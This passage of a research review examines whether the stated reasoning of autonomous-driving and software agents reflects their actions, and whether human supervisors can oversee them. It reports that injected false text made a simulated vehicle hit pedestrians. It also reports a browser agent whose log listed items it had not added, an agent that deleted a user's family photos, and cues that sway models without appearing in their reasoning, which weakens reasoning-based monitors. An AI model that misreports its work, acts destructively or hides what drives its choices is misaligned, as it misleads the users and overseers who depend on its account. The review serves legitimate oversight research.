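The actual results, in metres, were as follows. The last column gives the effect of blanking, and the others are net of the paraphrase.

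| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

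AutoVLA and ORION reacted mainly to whether normal text was present. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an average effect 15.65% as large as that of blanking, compared with 3.26% for the three edits that changed its meaning. Rewriting ORION's decision moved the path no more than a paraphrase did.

Alpamayo 1.5 behaved very differently. Deleting its text had about the same effect as paraphrasing it, but changing the meaning had an effect 14% to 20% as large as that of blanking. The model apparently doesn't need the text to plan a path, but false text can still change the path. Alpamayo-R1 falls in between, since it reacted strongly to the rewritten decision but only slightly to the other two changes of meaning.

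Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. This is convincing for AutoVLA and ORION, but for Alpamayo 1.5 it depends on what the effect is compared with. Blanking the cameras removes almost everything a driver needs, so an effect a fifth as large is not obviously small. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the model's path 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did. The measure ignores the direction of that shift, although 2.1 m to the left may put the car in another lane and 2.1 m further ahead may be safe.

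The subtraction can also hide an effect. If negation moves a path 0.3 m to the left and the paraphrase moves it 0.3 m to the right, the score is zero even though the two paths are 0.6 m apart.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether paths changed in the direction the inserted text called for. The researchers tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator, and confirmed that reinserting a model's own text did not change its planned path. On an empty road, a false text about a car ahead reduced the distance Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 m. A text about a pedestrian reduced it by 0.35 m, and one that called for acceleration increased it by 0.08 m. When the researchers inserted the text about the car at every step, the vehicle was 20.1 m behind where it would normally have been after 5.9 seconds.

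ORION's text also affected its path, but not through its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues inserted a text that ORION had produced while braking into every step of another run. The planned distance fell in 81.9% of steps, and in 81.4% when they shuffled the words into nonsense. Replacing the text with repetitions of the word "depicts" reduced the distance in 90.4% of steps, and by nearly twice as much on average. An engineer who compared the original text only with an empty one might have concluded that ORION brakes for the reasons it gives.

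A further test put real obstacles on the simulated road while the text still described the road as clear. Without this text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time. With it, the vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the text can override the image only when the obstacle is not very prominent.

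Their results seem to conflict with *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), in which replacing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres didn't change the path, whichever inputs were hidden from the model. That experiment covered only one scene, however, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the size of their own effects as an upper bound. Alpamayo learned from real images, so the simulator's artificial ones probably weakened its vision and increased the text's influence. Manalu and colleagues used real images and found a moderate average effect, which is compatible with a large effect in some scenes and none in others. Chembu and colleagues may have picked a scene where the image dominates, as it did with the stopped car, but nobody has tested that explanation.

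It is also unclear why the two Alpamayo models differ. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5, and they attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo 1.5 received. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning raised the consistency between reasoning and action in Alpamayo-R1 by 37%, but according to Manalu and colleagues, the released version they tested had not had this training. They describe the two models as otherwise alike, but Nguyen and colleagues note that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

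### Removing what the model named

Stated reasoning could be inconsistent with the scene as well as with the path. To test this, Manalu and colleagues identified the object cited in a model's reasoning, erased it from the camera images along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They edited images for 425 objects across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models.

The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. The path did not always change, however. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's original reasoning was to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the reasoning was to nudge left because of a different vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

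Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, mention another experiment of this kind, in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1. The path deviated 5.3 times as much when the stated reasoning changed as when it stayed the same. A change in the text is therefore a useful warning sign, but the result doesn't show that the text caused the deviation. Just as a real trolley in the aisle could change both a vehicle's stated reasoning and its braking, a large disturbance could easily change both the text and the path.

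Chembu and colleagues asked models directly about causes. Suppose a car approaches a green light, with a pedestrian waiting beside the crossing and another car parked at the roadside. The green light explains why the car proceeds. The pedestrian doesn't affect that decision yet but would after stepping into the road, and the parked car is irrelevant. The benchmark contains 7,285 questions about such differences. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, but this may understate its ability because answers in an unreadable format count as wrong.

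Across the 13 models, answer accuracy was almost unrelated to path accuracy (correlation −0.1), though a sample of 13 is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The model with the most accurate paths ranked only seventh on the questions, so a buyer can learn little about how well a vehicle drives from how sensibly it answers questions.

### When the sentence and the path disagree

A supervisor will usually see only unedited reasoning, so it matters how often that reasoning matches the path the model produces with it. Manalu and colleagues selected cases in which a model's reasoning included a planned move to the left or right, and checked which side the path ended on.

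| Model and data | Cases in which the path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's text predicts the car's direction well, although editing the text's meaning has little effect. Alpamayo 1.5 responds more to its text, but on this measure the text predicts direction no better than chance. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with speed. ORION's stated intention agreed with its action in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance, while Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell to 13% as it approached a stopped car. They attribute ORION's agreement to its text and path responding separately to the same image. Part of Alpamayo's disagreement comes from timing, because the model brakes early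 and is already crawling when its stated intention is still to slow down.

The coin-toss result probably understates how well Alpamayo's text matches its path. A car that nudges left around a truck on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started. Yu and colleagues measure a path relative to its lane because of this problem with curves. Human annotators in their study examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5. They set aside 50 because the reasoning was unreliable, and judged that the path matched the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the other 100. That figure also covers speed decisions, so it can't replace the 46%, but it suggests that the text is more informative than a coin toss.

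In 43 of the 50 unreliable cases, the reasoning misdescribed the scene or lacked support in the images, for example by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. The reasoning was reliable in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases but in only 16 of 42 lane changes, where a passenger or remote operator would have more use for it. Yu and colleagues chose the cases to cover a wide range of situations, so these rates don't show how often Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning is unreliable in everyday driving. A single annotator also labelled most of the cases.

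Disagreement between the text and the path can serve as an alarm. Among the 100 cases with reliable reasoning, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching paths. This works even if the text played no part in choosing the path. If a warehouse vehicle outputs "Stop for the trolley" but plans to accelerate, at least one of the two is wrong, and a monitor could stop the vehicle without finding out which.

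Such a monitor needs a program that can compare a sentence with a list of coordinates. Yu and colleagues tested four language models on this task. The models' F1 scores for detecting mismatches ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 with information about the lanes and from 0.56 to 0.62 without it. False alarms were still common, and the monitor cannot detect an unsafe path that agrees with the text. People had also removed the unreliable reasoning before this test, and a vehicle on the road would have to do that automatically.

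### Training the action to follow the text

Foutter and colleagues try to define full agreement. They divide a decision into a chain that runs from the observation o to a scene description z₁, a justification z₂, a stated manoeuvre z₃ and the action a. A model is faithful in their strict sense if information from the scene can reach the action only along this chain. For example, if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, whatever the cameras show.

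That is hard to test during training, so they use a weaker condition. For each of five pairs in the chain, a judgement R equals 1 if the later item is consistent with the earlier one and 0 if it isn't:

$$F = R(o,z_1)\;R(z_1,z_2)\;R(z_2,z_3)\;R(z_3,a)\;R(z_2,a)$$

F equals 1 only if all five pairs are consistent. They argue that a faithful model always scores 1 if the judge never errs. In a faithful model each step comes only from the one before, so every neighbouring pair is consistent. The justification z₂ and the action a are not neighbours, but z₂ can affect a only through z₃, so the action must also be traceable to the justification, which makes all five factors 1.

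Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A vehicle could describe the trolley, give it as a reason to stop, state that it will stop and then stop, which satisfies all five checks. But if the decoder based the stop on the image alone, the vehicle would still stop after someone changed the text to "the aisle is clear".

Even the first half of the argument assumes that when one step causes the next, it does so through its meaning. A model that had learned to turn right whenever its text read "turn left" would pass all its information through the text and still fail the checks. Repeating the word "depicts" made ORION plan to cover less ground, which suggests that text can affect a model's plans in ways unrelated to its meaning.

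The strict definition is also stricter than is useful for a vehicle, because a decoder that received only the words "turn right" would have no information about where the kerb was. A more practical requirement is that the text determine the manoeuvre and the images supply the details needed to carry it out.

Foutter and colleagues trained a model called Pinocchio to judge the five pairs and used its scores as an extra reward. They then tested the resulting driving model on about 20,000 new scenes from Germany, against versions with other rewards:

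| Reward in further training | Path error (m) | Consistent overall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.12 | 27.7 |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4 |
| Reasoning that agrees with the expert's | 4.28 | 57.5 |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 | 61.4 |

Training with Pinocchio's reward raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with training only for an accurate path, but it also increased path error by about 4%. Compared with rewarding agreement with the expert's reasoning, the gain was only about 4 points. Google's Gemini model produced the labels used to train Pinocchio and also scored these results, so part of the improvement may reflect Gemini's biases. However, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human annotators in most cases.

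The researchers also used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to images of 66 scenes. Their model responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. They present this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes, and both models failed in more than 90% of cases.

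Zhang and colleagues tie the action more closely to the text in their model, Commit2Drive. The language model chooses one of four speed decisions (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) and a target, such as the speed to reach, and the planner receives both as a code. To teach the planner that the decision matters, the researchers add examples that recordings lack. They calculate how the car would have moved in the same scene under each of the other permissible decisions. Without these examples, the planned path contradicted the stated decision in 25% of frames, compared with 2% when they were included.

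In simulated driving, Commit2Drive's planned path contradicted its stated decision in 1.8% of frames, compared with 83.5% for MindDrive, although the 1.8% comes from only ten routes. When the researchers forced a different decision on Commit2Drive, the path followed it in at least 99% of frames. This intervention is much stronger evidence than agreement alone, but it covers only the speed decision. For the explanation "slow down because of the pedestrian", the test supports "slow down" but doesn't show whether the pedestrian was the reason.

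The car's actual motion still differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames. A car makes a new plan at every step and carries out only the beginning of each one. It may plan to slow down over three seconds, then find half a second later that the road is clear and plan to keep its speed. The statement of the first plan would be correct but wouldn't describe what the car did, so an accident investigator would need a log of the motion as well as the text.

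Binding a model's actions more tightly to its stated reasoning also makes errors in the text more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model that acts on its reasoning also acts on the mistakes in it, whereas ORION is protected because the meaning of its text hardly affects what it does. Commit2Drive reduces the risk by excluding decisions that conflict with what it perceives, such as accelerating towards a red light. This doesn't help if the perception is wrong, because the model can't exclude a decision on account of a trolley it hasn't detected.

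### Reasoning in software agents

A software agent that schedules warehouse vehicles might write "Vehicle 12 has a low battery, so it should charge next" and then issue the command. The reasoning and the command are both text, so a reader can compare them directly. The command can still depend on something other than the stated reason, because the language model that generates it also has access to the rest of its input, including its instructions and earlier messages.

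The tests on driving models come from research on language models. Manalu and colleagues distinguish two kinds: in one, researchers edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and in the other, they add a cue to the input to see whether the reasoning mentions it. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment of the second kind by Turpin and colleagues, in which cues that never appeared in the stated reasoning shifted a model's answers by up to 36%. For the scheduling agent, such a cue might be a message that lists one supplier's vehicles first. If the agent then favoured those vehicles and gave their batteries as the reason, a supervisor who read only the reasoning would have no reason to suspect that the order of the list had affected the choice.

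Manalu and colleagues note that omitting one influence doesn't prove the rest of the stated reasoning false. The vehicle's battery may really have been low, and this may also have affected the decision. But the omission limits what a monitor can find by reading the text. Yu and colleagues cite research in which monitors detected changes in a model's behaviour far less reliably when the changes were induced implicitly than when the model had received explicit instructions. A monitor would therefore be more likely to notice an explicit order to favour the supplier than a preference the agent had picked up from the order of a list. An engineer could test for such a preference by reordering the list and running the agent again.

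## Whether people can predict and correct a system from its explanations

An engineer can test an agent directly by reordering a list and running the agent again, but most people can only read the explanation they receive. The use premise requires that these readers can predict what the system will do or catch its errors. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not let them do either, so researchers have to test explanations on people.

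### Five outcomes that studies confuse

These tests measure at least five things. Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation, and trust is how willing they are to rely on the system. Prediction is whether they can tell what the system will do next. Error-catching is whether they notice a wrong decision before accepting it. Team performance is how well the person and the system do the job together. A warehouse supervisor could like the vehicle's explanations and trust the vehicle, yet not know that it will keep going when the message it relies on is out of date.

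Studies sometimes measure one outcome and draw conclusions about another. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), 32 participants chose which of two explanations was more helpful. They preferred a language model's explanations to template-generated ones, and did not prefer human-written explanations to the model's. The researchers concluded that the model's explanations were useful, although participants did not have to use them for any task. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) describes a similar comparison in which participants could see what the agent did next, so they could at least notice when a fluent explanation was false. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests use better, because participants first predict an agent's behaviour and then rate their satisfaction and trust separately.

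### One hundred decisions

People have calibrated trust in a system if they rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) counts both over-trust and distrust as misplaced trust.

Suppose the warehouse vehicles propose to continue at 100 half-hidden crossings, and that 90 of these proposals are right and 10 are wrong. Operators accept or reject each one.

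| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 80 | 88 |
| Right decisions rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong decisions caught | 6 | 3 |
| Correct judgements in total | 86 | 91 |

With the explanations, the operators catch 3 errors instead of 6, and the vehicles make eight fewer needless stops. The explanations therefore do harm overall if a missed error is more than 8/3, or about 2.7, times as bad as a needless stop, even though the last row alone makes them look helpful. With the earlier rewards of 1 for a clean pass and −100 for a collision, the total loss rises from 410 to 702.

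Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general readiness to say yes. They measure the ability as:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of right decisions that the operators accept, F is the share of wrong decisions that they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Without explanations, d′ is 1.22 − (−0.25) = 1.47. With explanations, it is almost the same, at 2.01 − 0.52 = 1.49. On this measure, the explanations have made the operators more likely to accept decisions but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Researchers who measured only trust or acceptance would conclude that the explanations had succeeded.

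### Checking a software agent's work

Some of the most direct recent evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that does tasks in a web browser and displays a step-by-step account of its work. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm gave it three tasks. The people and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent added two items to the basket but logged three, and the participant believed the log. The log was clear and relevant, but it was false, so the participant couldn't use it to catch the error.

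The researchers then built a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Another 12 employees each judged four finished answers with this display and four with a version of the original display. Half of the answers were wrong.

Participants judged 77.1% of the answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the old one. The effect size, Hedges' g, was only 0.18, where 0.8 counts as large (g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from the right answers, of which participants rejected two with the old display and none with the new one.

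Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed more:

| Judgement | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the old display, participants were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have asked for a second opinion on hesitant approvals. With the new display, participants were about equally confident in both cases. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was much higher with the new display (g = 0.85), but this estimate comes from only 11 judgements with each display, and its confidence interval extends almost to zero.

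In these studies, participants who accepted wrong answers often argued that the agent's process had been reasonable. The new display may have encouraged this, because its marks followed the agent's own account and gave a green tick to any requirement the account wrongly described as met.

The experiment compared two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show whether either is better than none. Participants could also use the browser to redo a task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday use.

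### Predicting what game agents will do

An older experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), did include a group without explanations. Its 124 participants, who had no background in AI, watched an agent play a simple war game. At each of 14 points, the agent had to attack one of four objects. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars (a chart of the values from reward decomposition), a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted each attack before they saw it explained, so the explanations could only help with later predictions. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

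People who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The published test statistic implies that the explanations accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores between these two groups, a moderate effect. Across all four groups, reward bars accounted for about 5% and saliency maps for about 2%, though the effect of the maps was not statistically significant.

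Predictions did not show the same benefit. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the group that predicted best varied from decision to decision. At three points, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. At one of these points, the simple rule "attack the enemy with the lowest health" gave the right answer, while some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, even though everyone had eight minutes for most decisions.

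The reward bars helped some people find a fault. The agent predicted penalties for damaging friendly units even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random during training. Eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. Finding such a fault would be useful to a developer, but most participants who saw the bars missed it.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, combined saliency maps with summaries of an agent's behaviour. Choosing the moments in the summaries intelligently improved people's analysis of the agents, but adding the maps had mixed results. In a follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) attributed the mixed results to people's difficulty interpreting the maps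 and tried reward bars instead.

In two experiments, participants tried to work out the priorities of agents driving on a simulated highway or playing Pac-Man. One highway agent earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane, while another earned 1, 3 and 8 for the same things. Reward bars helped people identify the priorities, and in Pac-Man well-chosen summaries helped too. Combining the two was useful when the agents' priorities differed only slightly. Reward bars have an advantage in this test because they show an agent's priorities almost directly. Participants did not have to recognize that a car was about to make a mistake, which is harder.

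### Approving the rules in advance

A supervisor could avoid judging decisions one at a time by approving the rules that a system has to follow. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can do this with signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. For example:

$$G_{[0,30]}(d \geq 3)$$

This rule requires the distance d to be at least 3 m from second 0 to second 30. If a planner obeys it, the rule accurately describes a limit on the planner's behaviour, and researchers often call such rules interpretable. Siu and colleagues found claims of this kind in 25 papers from 2012 to 2022, none of which had been tested on anyone but the papers' own authors.

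In one experiment, 62 participants each judged 30 sets of rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. A set was valid only if every plan that obeyed it would win. It was invalid if no plan could obey it, or if some plan could obey it and still lose. Participants got 45% right on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points), compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. They were usually right about valid rules (Cohen's d = 0.82) and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss (d = −1.12). Translating the rules from formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

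Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Suppose a rule requires the warehouse vehicle to reach the loading bay within 60 seconds and stay out of aisle 3 for the first 30. A supervisor might picture a route that avoids aisle 3 altogether and approve the rule. But the rule also allows the vehicle to enter aisle 3 at second 31, when people may still be working there, so she has to consider every route it permits to judge it correctly.

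People may have spotted a problem slightly more often than the 45% suggests, because an answer counted as correct only if it identified the kind of invalid rule. But the rules were short and the opposing robots never moved, so rules for a real warehouse could be harder to judge. The bias towards approval is the more worrying result for assurance, because dangerous rules are the ones a reviewer most needs to reject.

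### Operators with more information

Studies of trained and simulated operators give more reason for optimism. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experimental studies that varied how much operators could see of an automated system's workings. Situation awareness is how well an operator perceives what is happening, understands it and can anticipate what comes next. Mental workload is how much of a person's mental capacity a task uses. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, performance is usually best at moderate workloads, since people become inattentive when they have too little to do and make more errors when they have too much.

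| Operator's role | Studies | Main results with more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | More accurate decisions in three studies, with no added workload |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Generally better awareness and performance, with some exceptions |
| Monitor only | 6 | No clear pattern, and little data on performance |

In some studies, operators became better both at accepting good proposals and at rejecting bad ones, which directly supports the use premise. They often had criteria to check the proposals against, such as the time or fuel an unmanned vehicle would need. That may explain why they did better than people who had to read through a software agent's account.

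The five supervision studies included three experiments with licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. In the first two, the displays gave more information about the automation of individual components, and the operators responded faster and reported a lower workload. In the third, an agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities. With these displays, operators detected fewer deviations and checked less system information, but their awareness and workload stayed the same. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away. A warehouse that put its vehicles' explanations on an extra screen could have the same problem.

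The review is better evidence of a promising trend than of the size of the effect. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the job, and samples ranged from 10 to 176. The studies reported their statistics too differently for the reviewers to calculate a combined effect size. Results can also depend on how awareness is measured. In one study, a test of what operators knew about the situation showed a benefit, but their ratings of their own awareness did not.

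Most experiments also contain far more errors than a good system would make. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final experiment, half of the answers were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the opposite problem, the automation conundrum, in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as a system becomes more reliable. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues also warn that high trust may reduce a driver's attention.

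### Five possible remedies

These results depend partly on which people and displays researchers tested, and training might improve them. Siu and colleagues found that people familiar with formal methods did somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.28) but were about as confident when wrong as when right. They cite earlier research in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. They propose teaching people to look for rule-breaking cases, as auditors do, but have not tested this. For the warehouse, trainees might practise finding the most dangerous route that a rule allows.

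Offering explanations only on request would reduce the amount people have to read. Anderson and colleagues recommend this because, for four of the 14 decisions in their study, at least 75% of people with no explanation predicted correctly. They did not test the approach, and it would help only people who know when to ask. The participant with the failed pizza order believed the log and so had no reason to question it.

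Contrastive answers seem promising because they fit the questions people ask. At one difficult point in Anderson and colleagues' game, 13 of the 19 people who predicted correctly had seen reward bars, which allow a comparison between actions. At another, everyone who saw only reward bars predicted wrongly, apparently because they also needed to know how much weight the agent gave to its own health. A contrast can also show how much an agent prefers one action without explaining why, as in a baseline explanation in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that compares an average Q value of 9.84 for going up with 9.66 for going down.

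Siu and colleagues suggest instead showing reviewers several sets of rules and asking which one is valid, so that reviewers cannot simply approve whatever is in front of them. This contrastive question directly addresses the bias the researchers found, but it too needs testing.

Showing a system's uncertainty could help people judge when to look more closely. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust when an automated vehicle clearly demonstrated its limitations. Several displays in van de Merwe and colleagues' review showed uncertainty and improved awareness, but they also added other information, which may have produced the benefit. The uncertainty estimate also has to be accurate, since a network that misses the grey trolley may still output high confidence.

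The case for automated checking is strongest when people can state exactly what to check. A solver can then search all the plans a rule allows for a dangerous one, much as Bastani and colleagues' solver did for toy Pong. The check must use evidence independent of the explanation. A program that counted the items in the pizza basket would have caught the false log, but one that relied on the log would have repeated its error. People still have to choose the right property to check, since a proof about aisle 3 doesn't protect workers in aisle 4.

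### When the vehicle acts within a second

None of these remedies gives a person enough time to review a fast decision. Suppose the warehouse vehicle is moving at 3 m/s when a trolley comes into view 8 m ahead, and the vehicle does not react. The supervisor needs one second to press the stop button, during which the vehicle travels 3 m. Braking at 1 m/s² takes another 4.5 m, so the vehicle stops half a metre short of the trolley. If she first spends a second reading an explanation, only 2 m remain for braking, and the vehicle hits the trolley at about 2.2 m/s.

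A large number of slower decisions can also overwhelm reviewers. In the final experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people took an average of 221 seconds to check an answer with the new display. If 40 vehicles each made one decision a minute and every check took that long, the warehouse would need about 147 people checking continuously. Checking a crossing would probably be quicker than checking a web search, but even at 10 seconds per check, the warehouse would need almost seven people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem oversight saturation. Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

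A software agent can often wait for a person before an irreversible step, and Magentic-UI has a feature for this. Without such a pause, an explanation may come too late even for slow work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how the software agent Claude Cowork was cleaning up a computer desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared. A warehouse vehicle can also stop and wait at a crossing, with some delay, but a car on a motorway may have no safe place to stop.

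Kong and colleagues distinguish soft protection, in which a system warns a person and explains the hazard, from hard protection, in which it takes control itself. A vehicle usually needs hard protection when a collision is a second away. But people who don't know how it works may react unexpectedly, for example by overriding a sudden stop because they can't see the trolley that caused it. Before the shift, they would need to learn when the vehicle will brake on its own. The explanation would have to help them predict its behaviour in new situations, and Anderson and colleagues' participants found such predictions difficult even with minutes to think.

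## Tracing a connected system from sensor to actuator

The warehouse vehicle's decision is one of several steps between a sensor and the brakes. Under the chain premise, an explanation must cover all of them, because a fault in any of the others can cause an accident even when the model works as its engineers intended.

### Faults outside the model

Suppose a sensor at each crossing measures how far the nearest object is from the vehicle's path. A gateway relays the distance, and the vehicle stops if it receives a value under 3 m. The table lists five invented faults, each with an explanation that is perfectly faithful to the model.

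| Fault | What happened | Explanation of the vehicle's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A trolley was 6 m away when the sensor measured it and 1 m away when the reading arrived | "Continue, because the distance is 6 m" |
| Wrong conversion | The sensor measured 8 feet (2.4 m), and the gateway passed on the 8 as metres | "Continue, because the distance is 8 m" |
| Merging | Two sensors measured 1 m and 9 m, and the gateway averaged them | "Continue, because the distance is 5 m" |
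| Wrong sensor | An installer had swapped two labels, so the vehicle received the 7 m measured at another crossing | "Continue, because the distance is 7 m" |
| Command not executed | The vehicle chose to stop for a trolley 2 m away, but the command never reached the brakes | "Stop, because the distance is 2 m" |

An engineer with only these explanations might look for a fault in the model, but the model has none. Raising its threshold from 3 m to 4 m would not prevent any of the five accidents.

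### Recording the whole path

Georgiades proposes an "Internet of Explainable Things" (IoXT), a set of requirements that would let people trace every important action of a connected system. He describes the path from the surroundings to the actuator and back in five steps:

$$e_t \xrightarrow{\text{sensor}} x_t \xrightarrow{\text{network}} z_t \xrightarrow{\text{model}} \hat{y}_t \xrightarrow{\text{decision rule}} a_t \xrightarrow{\text{actuator}} e_{t+\Delta}$$

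The state of the surroundings is e, the sensor's reading is x, and z is that reading after the network has carried and processed it. The model's output is ŷ, the chosen action is a, and Δ is the delay before the surroundings change. Shapley values and similar methods explain how the model gets from z to ŷ. In the conversion example, x is 8 feet and z is 8 m, so the error occurs between x and z, before the step these methods explain.

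Under the proposal, each step leaves a short record of the component's identity, the time, links to the records it used, the software or calibration version, the context (such as units) and an estimate of quality. The record also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the data, so that altering the data changes the code. In an example by Georgiades, a temperature sensor's record gives its units as degrees Celsius and its clock uncertainty as 2 milliseconds. Such records would expose the conversion error, because the same number would appear with "feet" in one record and "metres" in the next.

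He does not prescribe an explanation method or a network protocol. Any protocol is acceptable if it carries this information through every gateway, and a gateway that drops part of it has to report the loss.

Together, the records form a timestamped provenance graph, a diagram in which arrows link each event to those it fed into, changed or authorized. An investigator can trace back from an action to find the set of sensor readings that led to it:

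$$S(a_t) = \{\, s_i : s_i \leadsto a_t \,\}$$

The wavy arrow means that the graph contains a path from reading s_i to action a_t. An engineer can also trace forward. If maintenance staff discover that a crossing sensor was misaligned between 14:00 and 14:30, a forward search lists every decision that any of the forty vehicles based on its readings in that half hour. The operator can then check those decisions before one of them leads to an accident.

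Georgiades compares the complete system to a flight recorder spread over many devices. After a serious event, all the devices involved would save their records from the relevant period before newer data overwrote them.

### Counting the missing links

To measure how much of a path people can reconstruct, Georgiades defines trace completeness:

$$C_{\text{trace}}(a) = \frac{\text{required links that an auditor can verify}}{\text{all required links}}$$

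For the warehouse vehicle, the operator might require records of six links:

1. The sensor took a reading.
2. The gateway converted it.
3. The vehicle received the converted value.
4. A known version of the model processed the value.
5. The decision rule turned the model's output into a command.
6. The brake controller carried out the command.

If the gateway didn't log the conversion, an auditor can verify five of the six links, so completeness is 5/6, or about 0.83. Georgiades wants completeness of 1 for critical actions, a principle he calls "no orphan actuation". An orphan action is one that nobody can trace to the decision that authorized it and the evidence behind that decision. His orphan rate is the share of critical actions with completeness below 1, so the vehicle's action counts as an orphan. If the gateway never logs conversions, every critical action that depends on it is an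 orphan.

The formula is stricter than the definition. If only the sixth link is missing, an auditor can still trace the command back to the sensor, but the formula counts the action as an orphan. Georgiades also allows a system to mark a critical action as "degraded" when its trace is incomplete. The orphan rate does not distinguish marked gaps from unmarked ones, although an operator can respond to a gap only if the system reports it.

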